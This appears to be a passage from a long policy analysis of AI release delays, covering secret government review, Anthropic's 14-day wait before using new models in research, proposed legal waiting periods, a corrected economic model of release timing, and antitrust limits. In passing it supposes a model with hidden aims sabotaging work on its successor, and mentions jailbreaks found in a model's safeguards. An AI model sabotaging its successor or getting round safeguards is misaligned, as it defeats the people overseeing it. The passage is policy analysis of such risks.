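Unfamiliar risks are harder to find before release. OpenAI admitted that no evaluation can cover every product setting, multi-step attack or real-world use. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually, despite its testing. Dangers that depend on several AI systems working together, or on what users build around a model, may only show up after release. Glasswing also showed that 30 days is too short to repair most open-source software before attackers get the model.

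The Fable 5 case gives only limited support for a longer review. Weeks of testing missed a technique that came to officials' attention within three days of release. However, other models could already do what the technique unlocked, so the testers had missed a gap in the safeguards but probably not a serious danger. Outsiders also try far more things than a review team can. Another 30 days of review might have found this gap, but Anthropic would probably have gained more from being able to repair the filter quickly after launch, as it eventually did.

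A second review after release would therefore be more useful than a much longer wait before it, at least for closed models. A government that wanted to spend more time on review would do best to examine the open-weight models it currently exempts.

### Secret criteria and official discretion

Critics from both the left and the right have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the rules and open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Smaller firms may also stay out of a voluntary review because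 they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. A reader replying to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* compared published tests to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected that they were in a laboratory and reduced their emissions. Publishing detailed tests might also give attackers ideas.

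De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and classifying only the tests. US export rules have long worked this way. They gave the key length at which encryption software needed approval, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, the public threshold could be the computing power used in training or a described level of hacking skill. Computing power is only a rough guide, because later training can make a model more dangerous without using much more of it, but developers would at least know when to expect a review.

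She also wants a fixed maximum period, after which release is the default. Officials who wanted more time would have to name the law that allowed it and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. None of this would reveal a classified test. These rules would have changed what happened in June, when Anthropic received no specific reasons and OpenAI's preview had no required end date.

The list of approved customers needs similar rules. About 100 organisations had access when De Mooy wrote, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. A bank on the list can use the newest model to repair its software while a competitor that isn't on it waits. De Mooy also reports that, soon after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI's results for Kimi K3 came out later, so the instruction, if it existed, had exceptions.

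Discretion is most worrying when officials have a quarrel with one of the companies they review. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called the move "Orwellian". There is no good evidence that the June suspension was revenge, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But because the criteria were secret, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether officials had treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI.

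## Waiting before a new model helps build the next: Anthropic's 14 days

A government review before release does little to control how a developer uses its new model internally. The developer's researchers can work with the model for months while customers wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research meant to improve later models, Reuters reported. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

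A rival's announcement doesn't start or shorten the 14-day wait, and Anthropic could still respond to a rival by selling the new model on the first day. The rule slows development of the next model, because Anthropic must wait before using the new model to help build it.

### What the 14 days cover

During the wait, Anthropic's researchers presumably cannot have the new model write training code for its successor or design experiments to make the successor more capable. They can still use it to look for dangerous behaviour. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. For example, a better method for catching a model's mistakes may also make its successor a better programmer. A company that read the exemption for safety work generously could continue quite a lot of ordinary research.

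Whether a developer has to wait also depends on what "advances the frontier" means. If the frontier is the best model any company has built, a developer slightly behind the leader would never have to wait. If it is the developer's own best model, every new flagship would trigger the wait, but a series of small updates might not.

Anthropic disclosed several other delays on the same day, and it is easy to confuse them with this rule.

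| Measure | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research on later models | 14 days after training |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next Claude model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Hold on general releases | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Delayed internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | No published length |
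| Proposed legal wait | Use of much more capable models in research on later models, at every US developer | 60 to 90 days at first |

Only the first and last rows describe a fixed wait that would apply to each new model. The training delay applies to a single model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January. Reuters reported that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring in the meantime, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the hold on general releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

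### The wait Amodei wants in law

The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay about legislation. The essay proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and some control over the pace of the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could increase the period substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

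Amodei's other proposals could keep a dangerous model out of use even after its wait had ended. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that under these proposals the government could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If testers found a serious problem on day 50, officials could bar the model's use entirely, or the agency could lengthen the wait.

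Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. He opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Why the newest model gets special treatment

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the extreme, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, without any person intervening or understanding the process. He thinks no current model can do this but one may be able to soon. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away.

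There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to a summary by Lifland that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

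If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI alone has raised Anthropic's speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. This range covers both a useful tool and one that has transformed the company's research, so the estimate warrants caution.

Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, which may make even 1.8 seem low, but writing code is only part of the work. Many forecasters think the main limit is now "research taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and people still supply most of it. If models acquire it too, the speed could rise quickly.

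METR's report led Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, to move his forecast for an AI system that can fully automate AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of that happening in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thought people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace.

### How much time a wait buys

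During a wait, the researchers keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse, so a 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days.

A simplified calculation, not part of any published forecast, illustrates this. Let *W* be the length of the wait in days, and let *s* be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the old one. During the wait, the company does *W* days of work at the old speed, which would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore sets the company back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of work at the new speed.

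If a new model speeds up research by 20 per cent, *s* is 1.2, and a 60-day wait delays research by 60 × (1 − 1/1.2) = 10 days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

For comparison, if AI had made a company 1.8 times as fast, banning all AI help there for 60 days would set the company back about 27 days. Most of the benefit METR found comes from models that the company already has, which it can keep using during a waiting period.

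But the loss recurs with every new model, and a late model also delays the ones after it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds up these effects using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI "takeoff", the period when AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In the simplified calculation, a 60-day wait would take about 13 new models, each 20 per cent better for research than the last, to cause a 126-day delay.

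Lifland used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones: a system that fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work. For the longer wait, he assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and that it applied to every small improvement in a model. He called the second assumption generous, since a real law would probably cover only the larger steps.

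| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. They fit well with Gould and Bostock's, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modelling. If that modelling overestimates how much AI speeds up research, a wait would delay superintelligence by less, but there would also be less need to wait.

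Longer waits also seem less effective per day. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of the 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, while each day of the 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. This is probably because the wait itself slows progress, so a 60-day-old model is not as far behind the newest one as it would be without the wait.

In his first essay on pacing, in September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, The Indian Express reported. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Even if each extra day of waiting added as much delay as each of the first 60, the wait would have to be about 174 days to gain a full year. The agency in Amodei's plan could set a wait that long, but that is roughly double the longest starting period he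 suggests.

Anthropic's six-week training delay looks smaller still by this measure. Lifland's modelling suggests that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because six weeks is a long time to be without a new product when a competitor has one, but Anthropic's research continues during the delay and the January training run can use whatever the researchers have learned.

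Besides delaying superintelligence, the 14 days give testers time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. A model with hidden aims might sabotage that work or pass its aims on to the new model. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem. Lifland calls the delay "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is useful, though he wants a longer wait. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the period.

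### Starting the clock with a fingerprint

The end of training is hard to identify exactly. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), published nineteen days before Amodei's essay, suggested a more exact trigger.

A developer regularly saves versions of its model during training, called checkpoints. Under Wang's design, it would file a hash of a checkpoint with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The wait would start on the filing date and might last 10 days at first and eventually 90. If the developer changed the weights after filing, the hash would no longer match, so the developer could not file an early version and then use a better one when the wait ended.

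Wang's waiting period restricts the developer's use of the model more than Anthropic's does. Except for safety testing, it bars all internal use, whether by researchers or the sales department. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a task counts as research on future models.

The developer could continue to train the model itself during the wait. Wang considered pausing this training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would hold up their work. Improved training methods would also accumulate during the delay, and the next model might be a larger jump. Under her version, a developer that filed a checkpoint every day could always use one that was 10 days old, so the wait would be a constant lag rather than a series of stops.

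Wang's design also covers developers who improve a model in many small steps. A model family becomes subject to the wait as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Small updates therefore add up until one triggers a wait, even if none would when compared only with the update before it. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would be penalized, and a minimum capability level would exempt harmless models.

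In an emergency, the auditor could let a developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards body or legislature would then confirm or cancel the permission. For example, a developer might need a newly trained model to stop one that was already causing damage. Such an exception may be less necessary under Anthropic's 14-day rule, because the rule never stopped the company from using a new model for safety work.

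Wang expects the wait would have to get longer as models improve. Some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on a long task or remembers earlier tasks. Testers cannot easily find these problems in 10 days. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 14 days would become less useful for testing when testing mattered most.

### Letting only older models do the research

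The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies wait much longer, at least nine months after a model finishes training, before using it to conduct or assist AI research. The nine months are a best guess, since the group worked out its ideas in less than a week and calls them tentative.

Customers would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for research on its successor. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Under the nine-month rule, customers could have used it from that day to write their own software, but Anthropic could not have used it to develop new models until nine months after its training ended, probably in early 2027. The AI Futures Project considers this good for society because the public would see what models could do before those models began to speed up AI research.

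The rule would also slow progress most when progress was fastest. At METR's estimated pace of twice the historical rate, a nine-month-old model is about 18 months of ordinary progress behind, while a 14-day-old model is four weeks behind. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

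Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. Losing the exceptions would be a serious loss, because safety researchers who could not use recent models would have to check new systems with much weaker ones.

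In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) would also require public access during Amodei's wait, so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Outsiders found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, which is a good argument for this requirement.

Under Patel's version, a model too dangerous to release could not be used to build its successor either. That would conflict with Anthropic's current practice. Anthropic is holding back general releases with no fixed end date, but it can use those models in its research after 14 days. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies should not delay public release unless they also delay development and internal use. Otherwise, a company could get far ahead of anything the public has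 seen.

Under Patel's amendment, a company might release a dangerous model just to start the 90 days. Ninety days of public access would have been a dangerous way to learn about Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The amendment would work better with an exception for models that are dangerous in the wrong hands, as long as the company still had to wait at least 90 days before using them in research.

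### What Google and OpenAI did

Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has promised a wait of this kind. Altman, who backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. But a company can support a slower pace without limiting its own use of new models.

Critics contrasted Anthropic's caution with Google's behaviour. Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and in September Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement." The releases do not show that Google rejected Amodei's rule, because the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, twelve days before his essay. They also reveal little about Google's research, since a company could release a model every week and still wait 14 days before using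 each one to help build the next.

Google released four models in about five weeks, or one every 11 days or so. If a law made each model wait 60 days, Google's researchers would be using a model about five releases old. If the law covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, perhaps only one of the four would have to wait. The definition of "significantly greater" could therefore matter more than whether the wait was 60 or 90 days.

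### Who decides when the wait ends

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan depends on a regulator nobody can trust. He said Amodei wrote for pages about aligning AI but never discussed how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expected large AI companies, with their many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors.

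The first complaint isn't quite fair. Amodei asked for a well-defined administrative process when the government blocks a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Still, Le Pogam has reason to worry, since in June officials suspended two Anthropic models without telling the company specifically why.

A fixed wait is one of the safer powers to give a government, because officials cannot use it against a company they dislike if every developer waits the same number of days. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for limits on computing power, which also apply to all frontier companies equally. It thinks rules that require judging each company's risk are more vulnerable to a hostile or incompetent government.

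The agency's discretion to lengthen the wait weakens this advantage. If it could add 60 days for one company's model, it could decide which company led the industry. It would be safer to let the agency extend the wait only for all frontier developers at once, and only for a published reason. If the agency found a problem in a single model, it would then have to use its separate power to block that model, following the process Amodei wants for such decisions.

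In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also support preparation, but they are wary of creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define a threshold at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Companies that crossed it would then have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is more targeted than a waiting period for every improved model, but somebody would have to judge which research was riskiest.

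Le Pogam's point about shutting out competitors applies less to this rule than to most. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would not have to wait, because it doesn't train frontier models. A new frontier developer would have to wait, but it has the least to lose if its early models are no better than those already on the market.

### If only some developers wait

Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic, and the company can change it. Embedded evaluators could check whether Anthropic follows the rule, but they could not make another company adopt it.

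Other developers could at least copy the promise without losing much time. If each new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 14-day wait delays Anthropic by a little over two days per model. A rival that doesn't wait gains those two days, which is probably too little to change who is ahead. But because the delay is so short, the rule does little to slow development. A voluntary wait of 90 days would slow Anthropic much more and be much harder to keep up if no other company joined it. Companies might agree on such a wait among themselves, although Amodei has acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

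A US law would solve this problem within the country but would not bind Chinese developers, who are about six to seven months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate. If a 60-day wait delayed US developers by the 126 days (about four months) that Gould and Bostock calculated, and Chinese developers did not slow down, the US lead would shrink to two or three months. In practice, having fewer new US models to learn from would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat. ChinaTalk considers restrictions on research methods, including the use of AI to automate research, separately from release delays, and concludes that they would reduce the US lead but seem unlikely to eliminate it.

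How much of the lead is worth giving up depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hoped in September that another year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. On his view, a 60-day wait is a good first step, but any wait the United States could undertake alone without losing its lead would be too short.

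## Can a compulsory delay make releases worse? A model of release timing

Most objections to a waiting period are that useful systems arrive later and that companies that wait lose ground to those that don't. Qi (2026) raises a more worrying economic objection in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, arguing that a compulsory wait would make the released systems themselves worse, because firms would announce earlier, with cruder and more dangerous products. By this argument, any compulsory delay does more harm than having no rule.

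The paper is a preprint, posted on 31 March 2026 without peer review, and is marked "Preliminary and incomplete." Its proof about delays contains a mistake. When the mistake is corrected, a delay that applies to both firms postpones their releases but does not change their quality.

### Two firms deciding when to release

In Qi's model, two firms start developing an AI system at time zero, and each picks a release date *t*. The system's quality at that date is q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the speed of development. With γ = 1, quality starts at zero, reaches 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.86 after two, and levels off towards one.

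A firm's payoff is e^(−rt) × q(t) × its market share. The first factor discounts later income, and it shrinks by almost a tenth per unit of time when the discount rate *r* is 0.1. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, and the second gets 1 − α. Qi sets α at 0.7 as an illustration.

Each release also causes harm of (1 − q)², which is large for a crude system and zero for a perfect one. The firms ignore this harm. Social welfare, which includes it, is the sum of e^(−rt) × [q/2 − (1 − q)²] over the two releases.

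Qi does not specify the unit of time. The conversions below assume that *r* is a yearly rate, which would be usual for a company, so one unit is a year and a 30-day wait is about 0.08 units.

### Why a rival brings the release forward

A firm without rivals waits to release until the growth rate of quality falls to the discount rate, at t = (1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r) = ln 11 ≈ 2.40. Quality is then 0.91, and the discounted value of the whole market is 0.715.

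With a rival, each firm compares releasing first with releasing second. Once one firm has released, the other's share is fixed at 0.3, so it has no reason to hurry. Its best release date is therefore also 2.40, and its payoff is 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215.

The payoff from going first at time *t* is 0.7 × e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)). Very early on, this is close to zero, so each firm would rather let the other go ahead. At *t* = 0.38 it reaches 0.215, the payoff from going second, and from then on going first is better. Neither firm can safely wait longer, so the first release comes at *t* = 0.38, with quality of only 0.32.

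The result is sensitive to α. The table solves the same equation for other values, which are not in the preprint.

| First firm's share (α) | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Even a modest advantage causes most of the shift to an earlier release. A 60–40 split brings the release forward from 2.40 to 0.72. Adding competitors has a similar effect. If a third firm joins and the two followers split the remaining 30 per cent, as Qi assumes, the first release moves from 0.38 to about 0.17.

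Qi describes both firms as releasing at 0.38 but calculates the second firm's payoff as if it released at 2.40. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn 0.153 each, so either would do better by waiting, which would earn it 0.215. The payoffs therefore imply that one firm releases early and the other late.

This changes the welfare figures. Qi's figure of −0.587 without any rule is correct if both firms release at 0.38, but if one waits until 2.40, the same formula gives about +0.06. The difference in timing also weakens Qi's evidence. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks, as a striking confirmation of the model. Simultaneous releases would fit the outcome Qi describes, but not the one the payoffs imply.

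### The claim that a delay backfires

Qi then adds a rule requiring a firm to announce that its system is complete and wait for a period Δ before releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, because reviewers need a fixed version to examine. Qi compares this to drug approval, where a company cannot reformulate a drug during the review.

According to Qi, the firms would still release at 0.38. To do so, they would have to announce at 0.38 − Δ and freeze their systems at the lower quality reached by then. If Δ is 0.19, half of 0.38, quality falls from 0.32 to 0.17 and welfare falls from −0.587 to −1.144. A 30-day wait would lower quality to about 0.26.

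For waits of 0.38 or longer, Qi has both firms announcing at time zero. Quality is then zero in the numerical example, so the firms would be racing to sell a worthless product when either could earn something by taking longer. This suggests that something is wrong with the result.

### Checking the proof

The mistake shows up when the payoffs are written out.

1. A firm that announces first, at time *a*, releases at a + Δ with quality 1 − e^(−a). Its payoff is 0.7 × e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−a)).
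2. A firm that announces second, at time *b*, gets 0.3 × e^(−0.1(b + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−b)).
3. Both payoffs contain the factor e^(−0.1Δ), which is the same whenever anyone announces. The second firm's best announcement date is therefore still 2.40.
4. The first firm announces when the two payoffs are equal. Dividing both sides by e^(−0.1Δ) leaves 0.7 × e^(−0.1a) × (1 − e^(−a)) = 0.215.

This is the equation for the case without a rule, so *a* is again 0.38. The first firm announces at 0.38 and releases at 0.38 + Δ, with quality still at 0.32. Qi does the same division in the appendix and correctly notes that it gives back the original condition, but then concludes that the announcement moves to 0.38 − Δ, which doesn't follow.

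The wait delays both firms' income equally, so it doesn't make going first more attractive relative to going second. Suppose again that Δ is 0.19. A firm that announced at 0.19, as Qi predicts, would earn 0.118. If it instead let its rival go first and announced at 2.40, it would earn 0.211.

The next table compares the rules for two firms releasing together, with welfare calculated by Qi's method. The corrected row is not in the preprint.

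| Rule | Release | Quality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Delay of 0.19, according to Qi | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| Delay of 0.19, corrected | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.576 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.109 |
| Binding promise to wait until 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

The corrected delay is slightly better than no rule, but only because the formula gives less weight to later harm. If one firm releases early and the other late, the delay reduces welfare slightly, by the same 2 per cent.

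### What is left of the argument

Freezing a system wastes the waiting time. If development continued from 0.38 to 0.58, quality would rise from 0.32 to 0.44. Qi acknowledges that a delay without a freeze would give this improvement.

That doesn't quite follow either, because if announcing no longer stops development, a firm loses nothing by announcing at 0.38 − Δ, continuing to work, and releasing at 0.38 with the usual quality. So the early announcement that Qi predicts for frozen systems happens instead when systems aren't frozen, and it does no damage there. A short wait would then achieve nothing. To get the improvement, a rule would have to stop developers from starting the waiting period with an unfinished system, but still let them fix the system during it.

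In Qi's model, a delay can backfire only with a freeze, intense competition, and first-mover benefits that come from the announcement rather than the release. Qi calls the result "a specific but empirically relevant failure mode", not a case against all waiting periods.

The point about freezing has some merit even without the faulty proof. Qi notes, in an extension where progress is unpredictable, that a firm with a frozen system cannot respond to bad news. If reviewers found a fault on day 5 of a 30-day wait and the developer couldn't fix it until day 30, most of the wait would be wasted. Anna Wang's fingerprinted checkpoints are frozen in this way, although developers could file newer ones during the wait.

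### A wait that applies only to the second firm

A rival-triggered wait differs because the firm that announces first doesn't have to wait, and the second can keep improving its system while it waits. Qi does not model such a rule, so the calculations here apply Qi's equations to it and assume that the first firm announces and releases on the same day.

The first firm releases at 0.38, and the rule bars the second from releasing until 0.38 + Δ. The second firm would wait until 2.40 even without the rule, so a compulsory wait shorter than about 2.01, roughly two years, changes nothing by itself. Even a three-year wait would bring the first release forward only from 0.38 to 0.37.

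Real rival-triggered waits could still do harm. Qi's second firm can be so slow because it gets 30 per cent of the market whether it is a day late or two years late. In practice a longer head start probably wins more customers, so followers hurry and a 30-day wait would hold some of them back. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The leader could use that month in several ways. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how early users supply data that improves a system, and how customers who have built their work around one product find it hard to switch. A developer with a better internal model may also build the next one faster. The paper adds that these effects vary between uses, and other economists have argued that the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon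 levels off.

Suppose the rule raises the first firm's share from 0.7 to 0.8. Releasing second is then worth 0.2 × 0.715 = 0.143, and releasing first is worth as much by time 0.20, so the first release comes then instead of at 0.38. Its quality falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Under Qi's welfare formula, the net harm from the first release nearly doubles.

So a version of Qi's warning does apply to rival-triggered waits, although for a different reason. Such a rule makes being first more valuable, so firms rush. The ten-point increase is an assumption, and a wait of a few weeks might add much less. But the direction of the effect is clear enough to be a reason for making the announcing firm wait as well. A wait of equal length for both firms would not change the advantage of going first, and it would reduce the temptation to announce just to stall a rival.

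Assuming fixed market shares also leaves out prices. In a model of product launches described by Imperial College London, a company can gain by launching later because weaker competition lets it charge more, but both companies should launch early if one's product is far better than the other's. When launching later is an advantage, the second firm has less to lose from a wait than Qi's payoffs suggest.

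### A safety standard instead of a fixed date

Qi would regulate quality directly. Under a minimum standard, a firm may release its system once it is good enough, however long that takes, so the firm gains nothing by announcing early.

In the numerical example, the best standard is a quality of 0.93, which a firm reaches at time 2.64. Both firms release as soon as they reach it, because they have already waited longer than they would have chosen to. Any standard between 0.32 and 0.93 is better than no rule, while a higher one holds back good systems for too long. These results do not depend on the faulty step in the proof about delays.

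Welfare rises by 1.292 between no rule and the best standard, and 1.289 of that comes from getting the firms to wait until 2.40, as they would without a rival. Making them take account of the harm adds only 0.003. At these values, then, almost all of the loss comes from the race to release first. A tax equal to the harm closes only 54 per cent of the gap because it makes a crude release less profitable but still leaves a prize for being first.

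A quality standard is hard to apply because quality is hard to measure. Qi points out that the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for writing the technical standards its AI Act relies on, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice. Firms may also release earlier in countries without the standard. A fixed wait avoids the measurement problem, but a dangerous system can still go on sale when the wait ends.

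A rule can combine a review period with a standard, as the compulsory stage of Demis Hassabis's proposal would. China's rules are closer to this than to a fixed wait. Since August 2023, generative AI services there have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before they launch. Qi treats these rules as a real example of a compulsory delay, but a developer cannot satisfy them just by waiting. Qi leaves open whether they have lowered the quality of Chinese AI systems.

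### Finding out whether a system is safe

In Qi's model, everyone knows how dangerous a system is at each moment, but the main reason to delay a real release is that nobody knows this. Choi and colleagues include this uncertainty in their model, in which two firms can release in the first of two periods or spend it testing. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. Testing finds some proportion of unsafe systems before release.

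A numerical example, which is not in the paper, shows how the race starts. Suppose each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns its firm 1 per period, and an unsafe one loses it 1. Releasing without tests then loses 0.10 on average in the first period. Suppose also that tests are perfect, that the two periods count equally, and that the systems are similar enough that both are safe about 33 per cent of the time. The gain from going first is then about 0.33 times the amount by which the first firm's market share exceeds one half.

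| First firm's share | Gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | Both test first |
| 70% | 0.07 | Both test, or both rush |
| 90% | 0.13 | Both rush |

With a 90 per cent share, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.10, so both firms release untested systems even though both would earn more by testing. With a 70 per cent share, the gain is only 0.07, so a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to rush too. Two firms that release together split the market, so each bears half the expected loss, or 0.05, which is less than the gain. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

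In this example, a ban on first-period releases would give both firms the result they would have chosen together, although Choi and colleagues do not study compulsory waits. Such a ban would often be better for the public too. They find that welfare is highest when neither firm releases in the first period, provided that a catastrophe would be costly enough, the two periods count about equally, and tests are reasonably informative. Delay is useful here because the firms learn something during it, which Qi's model does not include.

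The opposite problem can also arise in the model. When tests reveal little, each firm may hold back in the hope of learning from the other's release, which delays useful information. A compulsory wait for both firms could make this worse. A rival-triggered wait would at least let the second firm learn from the first one's mistakes. Outsiders found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. A competitor with a similar system and 27 days left to wait would have had time to check for the same fault, though the first firm's customers would have been the ones to discover it.

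### When better systems are more dangerous

The most serious omission in Qi's model is harm that rises with quality. The model assumes that harm always falls as quality rises. That fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was so good at hacking. It would have passed a quality standard that only required a more capable model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* covers this case because its attackers and defenders both benefit from a stronger model. When everyone gets each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks in its simulations rises from 0.27 with OpenAI's older GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first returns the frequency to 0.27.

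The best head start for defenders in that calculation is 24 weeks, but this number is much less reliable than the case for having a head start at all. It falls to 12 weeks if there is one software flaw to fix instead of two, and it depends on a cost of delay that the researchers chose because no public data exist. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, adds that the value of a head start depends on whether attackers can find a substitute, how many defenders have access to the model, and whether those defenders use it.

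*The Oracle's Gambit* models only one AI developer and leaves competition to future work. With a second developer, a rival can end the head start at any time by putting a similar model on general release. A 30-day rival-triggered wait would have given Anthropic's partners 14 more days before GPT-5.5 came out, but in the paper's calibration a finished patch takes about nine weeks to reach all the computers that need it.

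## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to wait

A developer that gives defenders a head start needs its rivals to hold back too, and the simplest way to arrange that is for the companies to agree to wait. In the United States, that agreement may be illegal, because antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing not to compete, and agreeing to delay releases means agreeing not to compete for a while.

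### What section 1 prohibits

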